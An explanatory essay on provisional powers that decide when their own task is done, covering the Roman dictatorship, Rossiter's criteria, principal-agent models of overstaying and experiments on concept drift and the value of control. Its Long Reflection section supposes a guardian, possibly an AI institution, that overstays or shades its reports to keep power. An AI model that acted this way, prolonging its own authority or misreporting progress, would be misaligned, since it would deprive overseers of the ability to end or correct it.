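# Self-judged termination: provisional regimes that decide when their own task is done

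## What it means for a provisional power to judge its own end

A provisional regime is a government, office or assembly whose authority rests on a task and should end with it. The best-known example is the dictatorship of the early Roman Republic. Governments also take emergency powers until an emergency passes, assemblies sit until they have written a constitution, and revolutionary parties rule until they judge the people ready to rule themselves. Somebody has to decide that the task is finished. Often the holder of the power decides, which makes it a self-judged termination. Such terminations have a long history in politics. They have come up more recently in moral philosophy, because a few philosophers want humanity to spend a very long time working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible, and somebody would have to announce that the work was done.

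### The Roman dictatorship

In *The Roman Dictatorship* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC. Normally, the Senate advised the two consuls, who headed the Republic for a year at a time, that a crisis called for a dictator. One of them then named someone other than himself. Each appointment had a stated purpose, or *causa*. Usually this was "for the business to be done", meaning a war, but consuls also named dictators to hold elections in their absence, to put down sedition and, once, to refill the Senate after the slaughter at Cannae. A dictator served for six months or until he had finished the task, whichever came first.

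Cincinnatus is remembered for leaving his plough in 458 BC, beating the enemy and going home. In Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), he resigns on the sixteenth day of a six-month term as dictator. He could have resigned sooner, though the legend usually leaves this out. Livy writes that he stayed on for the trial of a man called Volscius, and that fear of him kept the tribunes, the officers who protected the common people, from obstructing it. The model dictator thus kept his office a little longer after winning the war, for a purpose unrelated to it. Manius Valerius had been stricter in 494 BC. As Devereaux tells it, he dealt with the foreign enemy, told the Senate that he could not settle the strife at home with a dictator's powers, and resigned.

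How firm the six months were is in dispute. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), wrote that no dictator ever broke the limit. Mark Wilson's book *Dictator* (2021) reads the record otherwise. According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s 2022 review of *Dictator*, Wilson finds dictators who stayed longer than six months, and suspects that the limit fell out of use early because the first dictators set a stricter example by leaving as soon as they had done the job. (Some apparent breaches are fakes. An official list of magistrates has four years in the late fourth century BC in which a dictator supposedly governed without consuls, and the historians whom Key to Umbria's *So-Called Dictator Years* quotes regard all four as inventions of the late Republic.)

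If Wilson is right, a dictator left mostly because he judged the work done and custom then required him to go. Wilson finds only one dictator in 66 cases who tried to outstay his mandate, which counts against the expectation that rulers who judge their own end will cling to office. Some of this record may be legend, since Livy wrote more than four centuries after Cincinnatus and, as Rossiter remarks, seldom resisted stating legend as fact when he was glorifying early Rome. But a great deal of it would have to be legend for the true record to be bad.

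### Condition, judge and default

Any clause that ends a power has three parts. The ending condition is what must be true for the power to lapse. The judge is whoever decides whether it has been met. The default is whether the power continues or lapses if nobody decides anything.

An ending condition can be a date, an observable event, or a standard that calls for judgement. The Roman dictatorship had examples of all three. Its six-month limit was a date. In 363 BC the Romans named L. Manlius Imperiosus dictator to drive in a nail, a religious rite against a plague, and his task ended with an event that bystanders could observe. "To put down sedition" is a standard, because people can disagree about how quiet a city must be before sedition is over, and those who disagree will often have something at stake.

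An event can be hard to distinguish from a standard. Rossiter notes that American statutes often granted war powers "for the duration of the present war". The end of a war sounds like an event, but the shooting stops on one day and the legal state of war ends on another, which somebody has to choose. By Rossiter's account, President Truman admitted that the emergency of the Second World War would have ended much sooner if he had not needed the war powers to deal with the strikes of 1946. A rough test is whether two people with opposite interests in the answer would still agree on it. They would agree about the nail, but evidently not about the war emergency.

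Even tying a power's end to a clear event does not help much if the holder can redefine the task. Manlius decided that Rome had really chosen him for his soldiering and began to behave like a full military dictator. Rossiter reports that he resigned only when the tribunes opposed him unanimously.

The judge may be the holder or an outside judge, a person or body other than the holder whose finding ends the power. A clause can instead use an automatic trigger, which ends the power on a date or when a measured event occurs, without anyone's finding. Rome combined these methods. The dictator decided whether he had finished, but the tribunes could force him out if the emergency had clearly ended, and he risked prosecution afterwards if he had stayed too long. On Rossiter's view, the calendar also limited his term, so his power lapsed even if nobody acted.

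Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919 set the opposite default, under which the president's emergency measures stayed in force unless the Reichstag, the parliament, demanded their revocation. He was then obliged to revoke them. This made the Reichstag an outside judge, but the president could dissolve it, and Rossiter blames its long absences for the worst abuses.

The holder of a provisional power can make a late error, keeping it after the task is done, or an early error, giving it up before. Most writers on the subject worry about late errors, but a rule that prevents one kind tends to produce the other. Quintus Fabius Maximus became dictator in 217 BC to fight Hannibal, who did not leave Italy until 203, so no six-month office could have seen the task through. Devereaux adds that the Romans later saw undermining Fabius as a disaster, because dropping his strategy led to the defeat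 at Cannae.

### Machiavelli, Rousseau and Rossiter

Machiavelli argues in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, chapter 34 of the first book of his *Discourses on Livy*, that Rome was enslaved by the authority citizens acquired through long commands. Some writers had blamed the office of dictator because Sulla and Caesar later took the title, backed by armies. Machiavelli replies that men with force can always find a title, and that they would have used another if the dictatorship had not existed.

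Machiavelli then explains why the ordinary office was safe. A would-be tyrant needs great wealth and many partisans. A citizen of a law-abiding republic cannot get these, and he would frighten the voters if he had them. The dictator held office for a short time and only for the danger that had called for him. He could do anything against that danger, without consultation or appeal, but he could not take authority from the Senate or the people or remake the constitution. Machiavelli credits the combination of a brief term, limited authority and an uncorrupted people. He does not ask who decides that the danger has passed, and he hardly needs to, because the term is so short.

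Devereaux gives a more practical version of the argument. The other magistrates stayed in office during a dictatorship and had no reason to obey a dictator who announced that he was staying on. The soldiers were citizens, and six months was too short to make them loyal to one general against everyone else. Most importantly, a dictator gained little by serving out a term that would soon expire anyway, while resigning quickly and conspicuously earned him a lasting reputation. On this account, the dictators' good record reflects how little they stood to gain by staying, and we can infer little from it about how the same men would have behaved with a longer term and a less visible task.

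In "The Dictatorship", a chapter in the fourth book of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau argues that a dictator's term should be "a very brief period, incapable of being ever prolonged". In a real crisis, he argues, the state is soon lost or soon saved, and once the need has passed a dictatorship becomes either tyrannical or idle. Most Roman dictators abdicated before their six months were up. Had the term been longer, they might have tried to extend it further, as the decemvirs, a board of ten chosen for a year, did. A dictator with six months had time to meet the need and none "to think of further projects". For Machiavelli, the short term limits what an ambitious man can accumulate, while Rousseau thinks it also keeps him from becoming ambitious. Rousseau's remedy is to fix the end date in advance so that no one decides when the task is done. This depends on the premise that the task is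 quick.

Rossiter, writing just after the Second World War, could not assume that an emergency government's task would be quick. He had studied such governments in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and he thought democracies would go on needing what he called constitutional dictatorship, a strong temporary government whose only purpose is to end a crisis and restore normal times. He set out eleven criteria for it, several of which concern its ending. Criterion 3 requires specific provision for termination before the dictatorship starts, criterion 10 forbids it to outlast the crisis, and criterion 11 calls for as complete a return as possible to the earlier state of affairs. Criterion 9 bears directly on self-judged termination, since it holds that the decision to terminate should "never be in the hands of the man or men who constitute the dictator". He presents it as a corollary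 of criterion 3 and of criterion 2, under which no dictator should appoint himself. Congress rather than the President should therefore declare the end of an emergency, and in Britain Parliament should do so rather than the Crown.

Rossiter drew criterion 2 from Roman practice, but criterion 9 is stricter than that practice. The Roman dictator normally decided when to end his own dictatorship, with the tribunes and a time limit as safeguards. Rossiter also knew how rarely modern states met his standard. He concedes that Lincoln was self-appointed and had no alternative, and that in practice those who wield emergency powers always seem to be the ones who decide that an emergency exists. A legislature that the executive controls through a disciplined party majority is an outside judge in name only. Rossiter calls his own list perhaps "doctrinaire in the extreme", and he qualifies criterion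 9 with "so far as is practicable and possible".

Criterion 9 rests on an old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, which holds that no one should be judge in his own cause. The maxim applies even to honest judges, because interest bends their judgement too, and onlookers cannot tell an honest finding from a convenient one. It is hard to apply to provisional powers because the interested party may also be the best informed. A general in the field knows before the Senate does whether he has beaten the enemy. Removing him as judge removes his knowledge along with his bias, which can mean that fewer provisional powers end too late but more end too early.

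Rome tried dictatorship without a fixed end date. In 82 BC Sulla had an assembly make him dictator "for reforming the constitution of the Republic". That purpose set a standard for when his task was done, but he had no time limit and nobody was in a position to contradict him. He resigned when he thought he had finished. Caesar's last dictatorship was *perpetuo*, which Wilson takes to mean for as long as Caesar saw fit. Caesar gave no sign of leaving, and his assassins ended his rule within months. Two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

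### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a provisional regime for all of humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord supposes that humanity first achieves existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or another irrecoverable disaster is very low. People would then have time to "reflect upon what we truly desire" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*). Ord calls this period the Long Reflection, and its ultimate aim is a final answer to the question of which future would be best. Meanwhile, humanity would avoid irreversible choices, such as spreading to the stars, because they threaten lock-in, in which values, rulers or institutions become practically impossible to change. In interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value. He would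 have AI systems contribute arguments, but thinks it reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it.

The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists widely varying suggestions for the length of the reflection. Ord says "centuries (or more)". The 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, says "perhaps tens of thousands of years". MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years in one interview and perhaps a million in another. He hopes that very well-informed people with that much time would reach convergence, the state in which considered moral views agree, or have stopped changing, after sustained reflection. He leaves open how to organise the period. If it has enforceable limits, though, it needs a guardian, meaning a human or artificial institution that enforces them and declares the reflection over.

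A guardian has to judge whether views have converged, because convergence is a standard rather than an event. People can agree because the arguments were good, because they are tired of the subject, or because the dissenters have gone quiet, and a survey of opinion would look much the same in each case. Views that have been stable for a century may still change. Continued disagreement is no easier to interpret, since the guardian could conclude either that people needed more time or that they had gone as far as they could. On the second possibility, MacAskill says that a failure to converge would make him more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter, and he allows that reflection might end in a compromise between values.

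There is also no standard for judging whether a guardian has stayed too long. It could overstay by five thousand years and still be within the published estimates of how long its task will take. Rousseau's short fixed term does not suit a task that nobody expects to be short. An emergency government can at least compare the present with the normal times it is meant to restore. A long reflection has no such baseline, because it is closer to what the jurist Carl Schmitt called sovereign dictatorship (in a 1926 text published in English by Endnotes), which founds a new order instead of restoring an old one.

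Rossiter's ninth criterion assumes that holders of provisional power who decide when it ends tend to postpone that end, which the Roman record does not obviously support. Because this is a claim about a tendency, neither the counterexample of Cincinnatus nor the supporting example of Caesar settles it. The claim is true if such holders give up power too late more often than too early, and do so too late more often than holders who face a fixed date or an outside judge.

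## Formal models of a guardian who gains from staying

Whether regimes that decide when their own task is done tend to stay too long depends on what they gain by staying and how good the evidence about their task can get. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these two factors interact, though nobody has fitted it to a real government.

### A stopping rule

Suppose that at the start of each period somebody must either end a provisional power or let it run for one period more. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the task is done. Let L be the loss to society if the power ends before the task is done, and let c be what another period costs society in money, liberty or postponed plans. Ending now carries an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so society should continue while

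(1 − p)L > c.

With L = 100 and c = 10, society should stop when p reaches 0.90.

The holder cares about all this too, but also gains b from each further period. The gain may be a salary or safety from enemies, or simply being in charge, which people in laboratory experiments seem to value for its own sake. The holder continues while

(1 − p)L + b > c.

A holder with b = 6 stops when p reaches 0.96. If b is above 10, the private gain exceeds the full loss from another period, so the holder stays even when p is 1.

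| Holder's private gain per period (b) | Value of p at which the holder stops |
|---|---|
| −20 | 0.70 |
| −6 | 0.84 |
| 0 (same as society) | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.96 |
| above 10 | never |

To turn these thresholds into time, suppose the task is to suppress a revolt. Every period is quiet if the revolt is over, and 80 percent of periods are quiet on average if it is not. Each quiet period therefore multiplies the odds that the task is done by 1.25. Starting from even odds, society would end the power after ten quiet periods, and the holder with b = 6 would end it after fifteen. Society loses 10 in each of the extra five periods but gains some protection against ending too soon, so its net loss over all five is about 17. If the holder's b is above 10, society eventually loses nearly 10 every period, for ever. The harm from a private gain is therefore modest when b is below c and becomes serious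 once b exceeds c.

That is only true if the evidence can keep improving, and often it can't. The streets are quiet whether a revolt has been defeated or has gone into hiding. If the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of defeat and no available evidence separates the two, p stays at 0.95 however many quiet years go by. Society would have stopped at 0.90, but the holder with b = 6 is waiting for 0.96 and so never stops. He doesn't have to lie to stay in office until he dies. He can publish an estimate in which an auditor would find no error, and truthfully point out that there is still a one-in-twenty chance of disaster.

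The auditor could not infer the holder's motives from his conduct either. A holder with no private gain who thinks that ending too soon would cause a loss of 250 instead of 100 also stops at 0.96. Such caution is sometimes right, because with the evidence stuck at 0.95 and c at 10, society itself should never stop if L is above 200. So the worse the feared disaster, the harder it is to tell a guardian who is overstaying from one who is doing his job.

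The private gain, b, can also be negative. A holder may want to fix its present view before further inquiry, or the next generation, overturns it. Each extra period puts that view at risk, so the holder leaves too early, at 0.84 if b is −6, at 0.70 if b is −20, and on the first day if b is −90. People who worry only about rulers staying too long might approve of this early exit. Sulla's resignation can be read this way, since he had already written the constitution he wanted.

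The rule overstates the case for continuing because it assumes that one more period is enough to avoid the whole of L, although a single period may do little to finish the task. It also gives the holder and society the same p, when the holder usually knows more. Economists have modelled this second problem more carefully, mostly with companies in mind. In their models, a "principal" relies on a better-informed "agent" who wants something slightly different. Here the principal would be a legislature or the public, and the agent the holder of the power.

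### Deadlines that move only for visible success

Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies an agent who wants to keep going for too long. The agent divides a steady flow of resources between a safe use and a risky project, which may be good or worthless. In the simplest version, a good project produces successes at random moments and a worthless one never does. Everybody can see the allocation and the successes. But the agent knows better than the principal how promising the project was at the start, and he values successes more than she does. She cannot pay him to be candid, so she can only restrict what he may do.

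As time passes without a success, confidence in the project falls. In Guo's model each party would give up when the probability that the project is good falls to

r / (r + (λ + r)η),

where r is the rate at which they discount the future, λ is the rate of successes in a good project, and η is the ratio of net benefit to cost, which is higher for the agent. With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, for instance, a principal whose η is 1 gives up at one chance in six. An agent whose η is 3 hangs on until one in sixteen.

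If the spread of opinions the agent might hold meets a certain condition, the best contract is a sliding deadline. The principal sets a date, and the agent does as he likes until then but has to stop when it arrives. Every visible success postpones the date. Agents with poor prospects still carry on longer than the principal would like, while those with the best prospects have to stop too soon, because she cannot distinguish them from agents who merely say their prospects are excellent.

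This contract is relatively easy to enforce. Guo proves that it is time-consistent, meaning that the principal never reaches a point where she would rather break it. But she must be able to recognise a success without relying on the agent's word, and to cut him off at the deadline. A company can do this with its own projects, and Guo gives the example of Google cancelling Wave in 2010 after it missed its targets. It is much harder for a parliament to do this to a government with emergency powers, and a parliament can always renew the powers on the day they expire.

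Guo's model fits provisional regimes imperfectly, because its agent should stop when the project looks hopeless, whereas a provisional regime should stop when it has succeeded. But the rule for extensions carries over. A regime would get more time for progress that others can see, and never for its own assurance that it needs more. Under this rule, the honest holder stuck at 0.95 would lose his power at the deadline.

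### When only the holder can see the progress

Outsiders often cannot see how far a project has progressed. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, consider a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first, while everyone sees the second, which completes the project. The agent can also secretly divert the money to himself, which slows the work. Green and Taylor find that the best contract relies on the agent's progress reports, even though they cite a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners said they had come across false ones.

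If the project needed only one breakthrough, the principal could set a simple deadline and offer a reward that shrinks the longer the agent takes. The fame that Devereaux thinks a Roman dictator earned by resigning quickly was a reward of this sort. A simple deadline fails when the project needs two breakthroughs, because an agent who hasn't made the first as the deadline approaches realises he probably won't finish in time and starts pocketing the money. The principal would like to dismiss him at that point, but if she announces that she will dismiss any agent who reports no progress, agents who have made none will lie.

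In Green and Taylor's solution, the principal guarantees the agent funding up to a soft deadline. On that date she asks whether he has made the first breakthrough. If he says yes, he gets a fairly short hard deadline to finish the job. If he says no, he goes on probation, and she cancels the project at random, with the same chance at every moment, until he reports progress and gets his short deadline. An agent who lies about the first breakthrough has to complete two stages in the time meant for one. An agent who really has made it would rather accept the short deadline than risk random cancellation. The principal does slightly better still if reporting takes the agent a little effort. She does worse if she designs the project so that even he can't see the first breakthrough.

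So self-reports can be useful, but only if the principal can verify the final result. The short deadline punishes liars only if everyone can see whether the finished product has been delivered. A regime that must decide whether a people is "ready" for self-government is never tested in this way.

The principal must also be willing to cancel good projects. Everyone in this model knows that the project is worth finishing, so when the lottery goes against it she will want to forgive the agent. If he expects forgiveness, the threat of cancellation has no effect. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues analyse projects that suffer setbacks and find that a sponsor who cannot commit to random cancellation gives the contractor more time instead. Even with the lottery, a project can overrun enormously and still be cancelled. A parliament seems unlikely to draw lots each month over whether to end a state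 of emergency. As Green and Taylor point out, a date drawn at random in advance and sealed in an envelope would work equally well, provided nobody opens the envelope early and the principal obeys the date once she has opened it.

### Who should decide the timing

In *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) ask whether a principal should decide when to act or leave that decision to an agent. The agent knows more about the right moment but prefers to act later or earlier than the principal would. She cannot pay him for good advice or commit to following it. One of their examples is a plant manager who puts off closing a failing plant because he doesn't want to move house.

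The paper includes a small worked example that translates easily into an emergency. Suppose the right date to end the emergency is equally likely to be any date between month 12 and month 24. A general knows the right date, but the legislature does not. He wants the emergency to end a month and a half after that date. The legislature retains the power to decide and repeatedly asks him whether it is time.

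The general says "not yet" until a month and a half after the right date, then recommends ending the emergency. The legislature now realises that the right date has passed and that waiting would only make things worse, so it ends the emergency at once. The general knows it will do this, so he has no reason to distort his advice any further. If he still hasn't recommended ending it at 22 and a half months, the legislature ends it anyway, because he has little left to tell it.

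The example also allows a comparison with a fixed date, which was Rousseau's remedy. Take the average squared error in months as the measure of how badly each arrangement does:

| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The general alone | 2.25 |
| The legislature, after hearing the general | 1.875 |
| A fixed date at month 18 | 12 |

The fixed date does far worse than even the biased general, and would beat him only if he wanted to stay more than about three and a half months too long. Unless the task is sure to be quick, as Rousseau assumed it would be, a fixed date ignores a lot of information. But the more the general wants to stay, the less attention the legislature should pay to him. Once his bias reaches six months, his advice comes too late to be useful, and the legislature should end the emergency at month 18.

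Now suppose the guardian wants to end the regime a month and a half early. When he recommends ending it, the legislature works out that it should wait another month and a half. He foresees this and shades his advice, which then loses most of its information. If his bias is small, the legislature may do better to let him decide. The 2015 working-paper version by Grenadier and colleagues concludes that owners should never delegate decisions like plant closures, though they may sometimes delegate product launches. Their analysis therefore supports Rossiter's ninth criterion, which keeps the decision to terminate away from the dictator, much more strongly when the dictator gains from staying than when he gains from leaving early.

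Grenadier and colleagues find that when an agent is in too much of a hurry, the principal does better to keep the decision until a certain point and then hand it over than to delegate it at the outset. This amounts to a minimum term, but she has to stick to it. In their survey of this literature, Horner and Skrzypacz note that the principal will later want to break Guo's best contract for such an agent.

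Grenadier and colleagues also consider a principal who may happen to discover the truth herself. This possibility makes the late-biased agent speak up sooner, because he has less to gain from waiting. An inspectorate can therefore make the general more honest even in years when it discovers nothing.

All this assumes that the general cannot control what information exists. Horner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov in which a regulator can recall a medical device, but the manufacturer decides when to test it and must publish whatever it finds. If their interests differ only a little, the manufacturer delays the decisive test until a bad result would make it favor a recall too. The regulator then gets full information, but late. If their interests differ a lot, the manufacturer releases just enough information to keep the regulator from acting, and the regulator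 ends up no better off than it would be without the tests. The manufacturer never lies, but it gains from controlling the tests, and a government that appoints its own commissions of inquiry into whether an emergency is over has much the same advantage.

A larger omission is that none of these models includes an agent who commands the army. In all of them, the agent stops when the principal decides to stop.

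### Fear of exit

A ruler can have a large b without enjoying office. Suppose he expects to be punished when he steps down, through prosecution or revenge, and the punishment would be as bad for him as losing 120 on the scale of the stopping rule. Staying only postpones the punishment, but if he discounts the future by 5 percent a period, each period of delay is worth 6 to him, and he behaves exactly like the holder with b = 6. If the expected punishment is worse than a loss of 200, he never leaves.

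The threat of prosecution, as in Rome, gives a dictator a good reason to leave on time. But once he has overstayed, he faces punishment whenever he leaves, so the same threat can become a reason to stay. Unlike a single large penalty, one that grew with every extra month would still give him some reason to leave.

An amnesty lowers b. If it cuts the expected punishment from 120 to 20, b falls from 6 to 1, and the ruler stops at 0.91 instead of 0.96. But his victims get no justice, and the next ruler, having seen this, has less to fear from committing crimes of his own. The amnesty also has to be credible. If the ruler thinks there is an even chance that his successors will revoke it, the expected punishment is 70 and b is still 3.5. The people promising the amnesty will soon be able to break that promise, so he may value it less than a home in a country that refuses to extradite him.

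### The case against an outside judge

Rossiter's ninth criterion rests on the maxim that no one should be judge in his own cause. The American legal scholar Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls this maxim a "misleading half-truth". American legislators set their own salaries, judges hear lawsuits about judges' pay, and agencies decide cases they have brought. Vermeule thinks there are often good reasons for such arrangements.

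There may be no disinterested judge to turn to. Somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it rules on the extent of their own power. In 1816 the Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overturn state courts on questions of federal law. As Vermeule reads Justice Story's opinion, if federal judges did not settle the limits of their own jurisdiction, state judges would do the same for theirs. Even where a neutral body is possible, the politicians who create it have a strong incentive to rig or weaken it. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the chair of the independent commission that drew the state's electoral districts.

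Neutrality also has drawbacks. An outside judge lacks what the interested party knows and can use the power to decide as leverage over that party. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, Vermeule recounts, Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to vote on their own pay, but he also feared that they would depend on the states if the states paid them. The Convention let Congress set its own pay. Similarly, a court that can end an emergency government can extract concessions by threatening to do so. A neutral body may also act too slowly. Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors by arguing that a well-timed offer to rebels might restore peace while a legislature was still assembling.

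The emergency example shows roughly when this argument succeeds. The general who always stays a month and a half too long has an average squared error of 2.25. He is a better judge than an unbiased court that typically misses the right date by two months in either direction, which scores 4, or a court that varies as much and also leans towards ending a month early, which scores 5. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2023), in *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information*, reach a similar conclusion in a formal model of a biased expert who investigates a question before deciding it. A principal who keeps the right to cut the investigation short and decide for herself gains when her preferences are far from the expert's, but may lose when they are close.

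So Vermeule's objection is strong when the holder's bias is small and the outside judge would have to decide in ignorance. It is weaker if the judge can hear the holder's advice first, since the legislature that listened to the general did better than the general alone. It has almost no force against a holder whose b exceeds c. That holder would stay even if he were certain the task was done, so his superior knowledge never affects his decision. Even a badly informed court would do better, provided it sometimes ends the power at roughly the right time.

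Vermeule wants interested parties to be watched. He advises institutional designers to ask what one more precaution would add to those already in place, and to look for substitutes. For example, each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. Voters can also be a substitute. Roger Sherman told the Convention he was afraid that members of Congress would set their wages too low. They would be doing so to look disinterested, much as a guardian might leave too early for the same reason.

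In these examples, the main checks on the interested party are elections, impeachment and rival branches of government, which continue to operate while it decides. A provisional regime may have suspended elections, or it may have the power to dissolve the body that could overrule it, as the German president did under the 1919 constitution. Vermeule's argument gives such a regime much less support.

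## Experiments on giving up authority and on noticing that a problem has shrunk

A holder of provisional power can stay too long because he overestimates the problem or because he benefits from staying (b in the stopping rule). Experimenters have observed both tendencies in ordinary people, mostly students, in short sessions and for small sums of money.

### Blue dots

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots on a screen, one at a time. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The colours ran from very purple to very blue. Of the first 200 dots, about half came from the bluer half of the scale. This share stayed the same for one group of students, while for the other it fell to 40 percent, then 28, then 16, for 50 dots each, and was 6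 percent from the 351st dot on.

The researchers then compared each group's answers on the first 200 dots with its answers on the last 200. The group with a steady supply of blue dots judged each shade as it had at the start. The other group now answered "blue" for purplish shades it had earlier rejected. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, and they looked for it in six more studies.

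| Study | Students analysed | What happened to the category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blue dots become rare | 21 | "Blue" widened |
| 2. Same, with a warning | 39 | Widened |
| 3. Same, with an instruction to be consistent, and pay for some | 91 | Widened, less so with pay |
| 4. Same, with a sudden drop for some | 37 | Widened about equally either way |
| 5. Blue dots become common | 22 | Narrowed |
| 6. Threatening faces become rare | 48 | "Threat" widened |
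| 7. Unethical research proposals become rare | 84 | "Unethical" widened |

In the second study, the researchers explicitly warned students that they would see fewer blue dots over time. In the third, they asked some students to do their best to give a dot the same answer if it came up again. They asked others the same thing and also promised $10 each to the five most consistent participants. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient for the drift was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. These coefficients don't translate directly into a number of misjudged dots, but they can be roughly compared. The bonus left most of the drift in place, and the instruction alone did not reduce it.

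Widening a category is not always a mistake. As Levari and colleagues point out, a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, and nobody can say objectively where blue begins. But many students in the third study were told to keep the category constant, and some of them also had an incentive to do so, yet they still widened it.

The seventh study comes closest to the work of a public body. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments, which other people had rated from ethical to unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reactions when it made them itch. Unethical proposals fell from a third of the first 96 to about 4 percent of the last 72, and as they became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A board that behaved like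 this would underestimate how much research had improved, even if every member were honest.

An honest judge of this kind can do a lot of damage when applying the stopping rule. In the revolt example, every period is quiet once the revolt is over, so a single incident proves that the revolt is still going on. Suppose an official who has nothing to gain from staying sees nine quiet periods and then, in the tenth, counts a tavern brawl as rebel activity. His estimated probability that the task is done falls to zero. He fully intends to leave, but he will keep finding reasons why he can't yet.

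The fifth study suggests the opposite risk. When blue dots became common, students stopped calling some dots blue that they had called blue before. An official in a worsening crisis might therefore start to treat conditions that would once have alarmed him as normal, and give up his powers too early.

### Telling people whether they were right

In a Harvard statement carried by Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert said that being aware of the problem does not prevent it, and that nobody yet knew what would. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) gave part of an answer. The study started from a puzzling result in older experiments, where people who searched simulated baggage X-rays for guns and knives missed more of them when weapons were rare, the reverse of what happened with the dots.

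Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference. They repeated the dot task online, with 51 usable participants, and cut the share of blue dots from 50 percent to 10. Each person did the task once without feedback and once with feedback after every dot on whether the answer was right. People widened their definition of "blue" without feedback, as the Harvard students had, but narrowed it when they got feedback. In a pilot version, the narrowing was twice as large as the widening (1.2 standard deviations versus 0.6).

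They think people without feedback can only keep track of their own answers. Someone who has pressed "not blue" forty times in a row may start to feel that a "blue" is due. Feedback also lets people see their mistakes, and more of these are false alarms when blue dots are rare. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results, except that people who had feedback in their first round did not widen the category in the second.

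Governments get only part of this feedback. If the police detain a harmless man, they seldom learn that he was harmless, because even a dangerous man would commit no attacks in a cell. If they release a dangerous man, they may find out very quickly. Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every answer, so their experiments did not test the effect of such lopsided feedback, but it seems more likely to encourage false alarms than to discourage them.

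Albrecht and Spektor (2025) review this research in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* and favour no single explanation. One possible explanation is that people rank each case against others they have seen recently, so a middling case looks extreme once the most extreme ones are gone. This fits a 2022 experiment by Levari, who reduced or removed the drift by widening the range of the rare category so that borderline cases kept their relative position. It fits less well with work by Devine and colleagues, who found the drift in judgements of women's body size but not of men's. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on correctly labelled examples. It erred in the opposite direction, missing about four in ten of the rare items, much as one would expect from the experiments with feedback.

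The basic finding looks solid for colours but less certain for moral and political concepts. The original groups were small, though each student made hundreds of judgements, and Levari was one of the researchers on the 2021 replication. Someone is still looking for collaborators on a new replication in FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry in a list of studies that researchers want repeated.

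### What people give up to stay in charge

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012) reports an experiment on whether people would pay to keep the right to decide. A principal and an agent must pick one of 36 cards. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one pays the principal the most, one pays the agent the most, and the rest pay nothing. Each player can buy a chance of seeing all the cards, and a better chance costs more. The principal starts with the right to choose the card and decides, before anyone looks, whether to hand that right to the agent.

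In one version, the principal gets 40 points from her own favourite and 35 from the agent's, so she loses little if he chooses. The agent gets 40 from his favourite but only 20 from hers, so he searches much harder if he is in charge. A principal who wants money should therefore always hand over control, but principals did so 43 percent of the time. Those who handed over control earned 26.6 points on average, compared with 18.4 for those who kept it. In a version where both players got 35 points from the other's favourite, principals should again have always handed over control, but they did so 36 percent of the time.

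Some of this could be confusion, but the mistakes ran mostly in one direction, since only about 15 percent of principals gave up control when they did better to keep it. Principals weren't too pessimistic about their agents either. Fehr and colleagues asked them how hard they expected the agent to search, and by those estimates 92 percent of the decisions to keep control in the first version were losing ones. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round version with larger gains from giving up control, principals still kept it more than 40 percent of the time in the second half.

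People seem to dislike being overruled. A principal who has handed over authority may find her favourite card and then watch the agent choose his own. Principals who had just been through this were less likely to hand over authority in the next round. When the experimenters prevented this by not letting principals search after handing over, principals handed over authority 67 percent of the time, against 41 percent in a comparable game where they could be overruled. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to regret, since the principal knows that she could have had her own card. They suggest that it strengthens the case for term limits.

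Vermeule objects that an outside judge knows less than the holder of the power. This ignorance may partly result from having no say. Depending on the version of the experiment, 30 to 50 percent of the players without authority did not search at all, although a small search cost almost nothing, while players with authority searched more than was profitable. A parliament or court might therefore learn more about an emergency once it had the power to end it.

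The card game shows that people pay for control, but it does not isolate how much they value it, because a principal might also be avoiding risk or trying to be fair. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) found a way round this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Their principal states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over a project, where effort is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. If she says 60, she should be indifferent between keeping control and handing over to an agent who chooses exactly 60. Each option is then a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later in the session, the experimenters show her both gambles again, without mentioning who has control, and find out what certain sum each is worth to her.

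If a principal cared only about the payoffs, the two sums would be equal. On average, principals valued the gamble from handing over control 16.7 percent more than the gamble from keeping it. If keeping control was worth 100 francs to a typical principal, she gave it up only when handing over was worth about 117. Most participants required some premium, and the premium appeared in all ten versions of the game.

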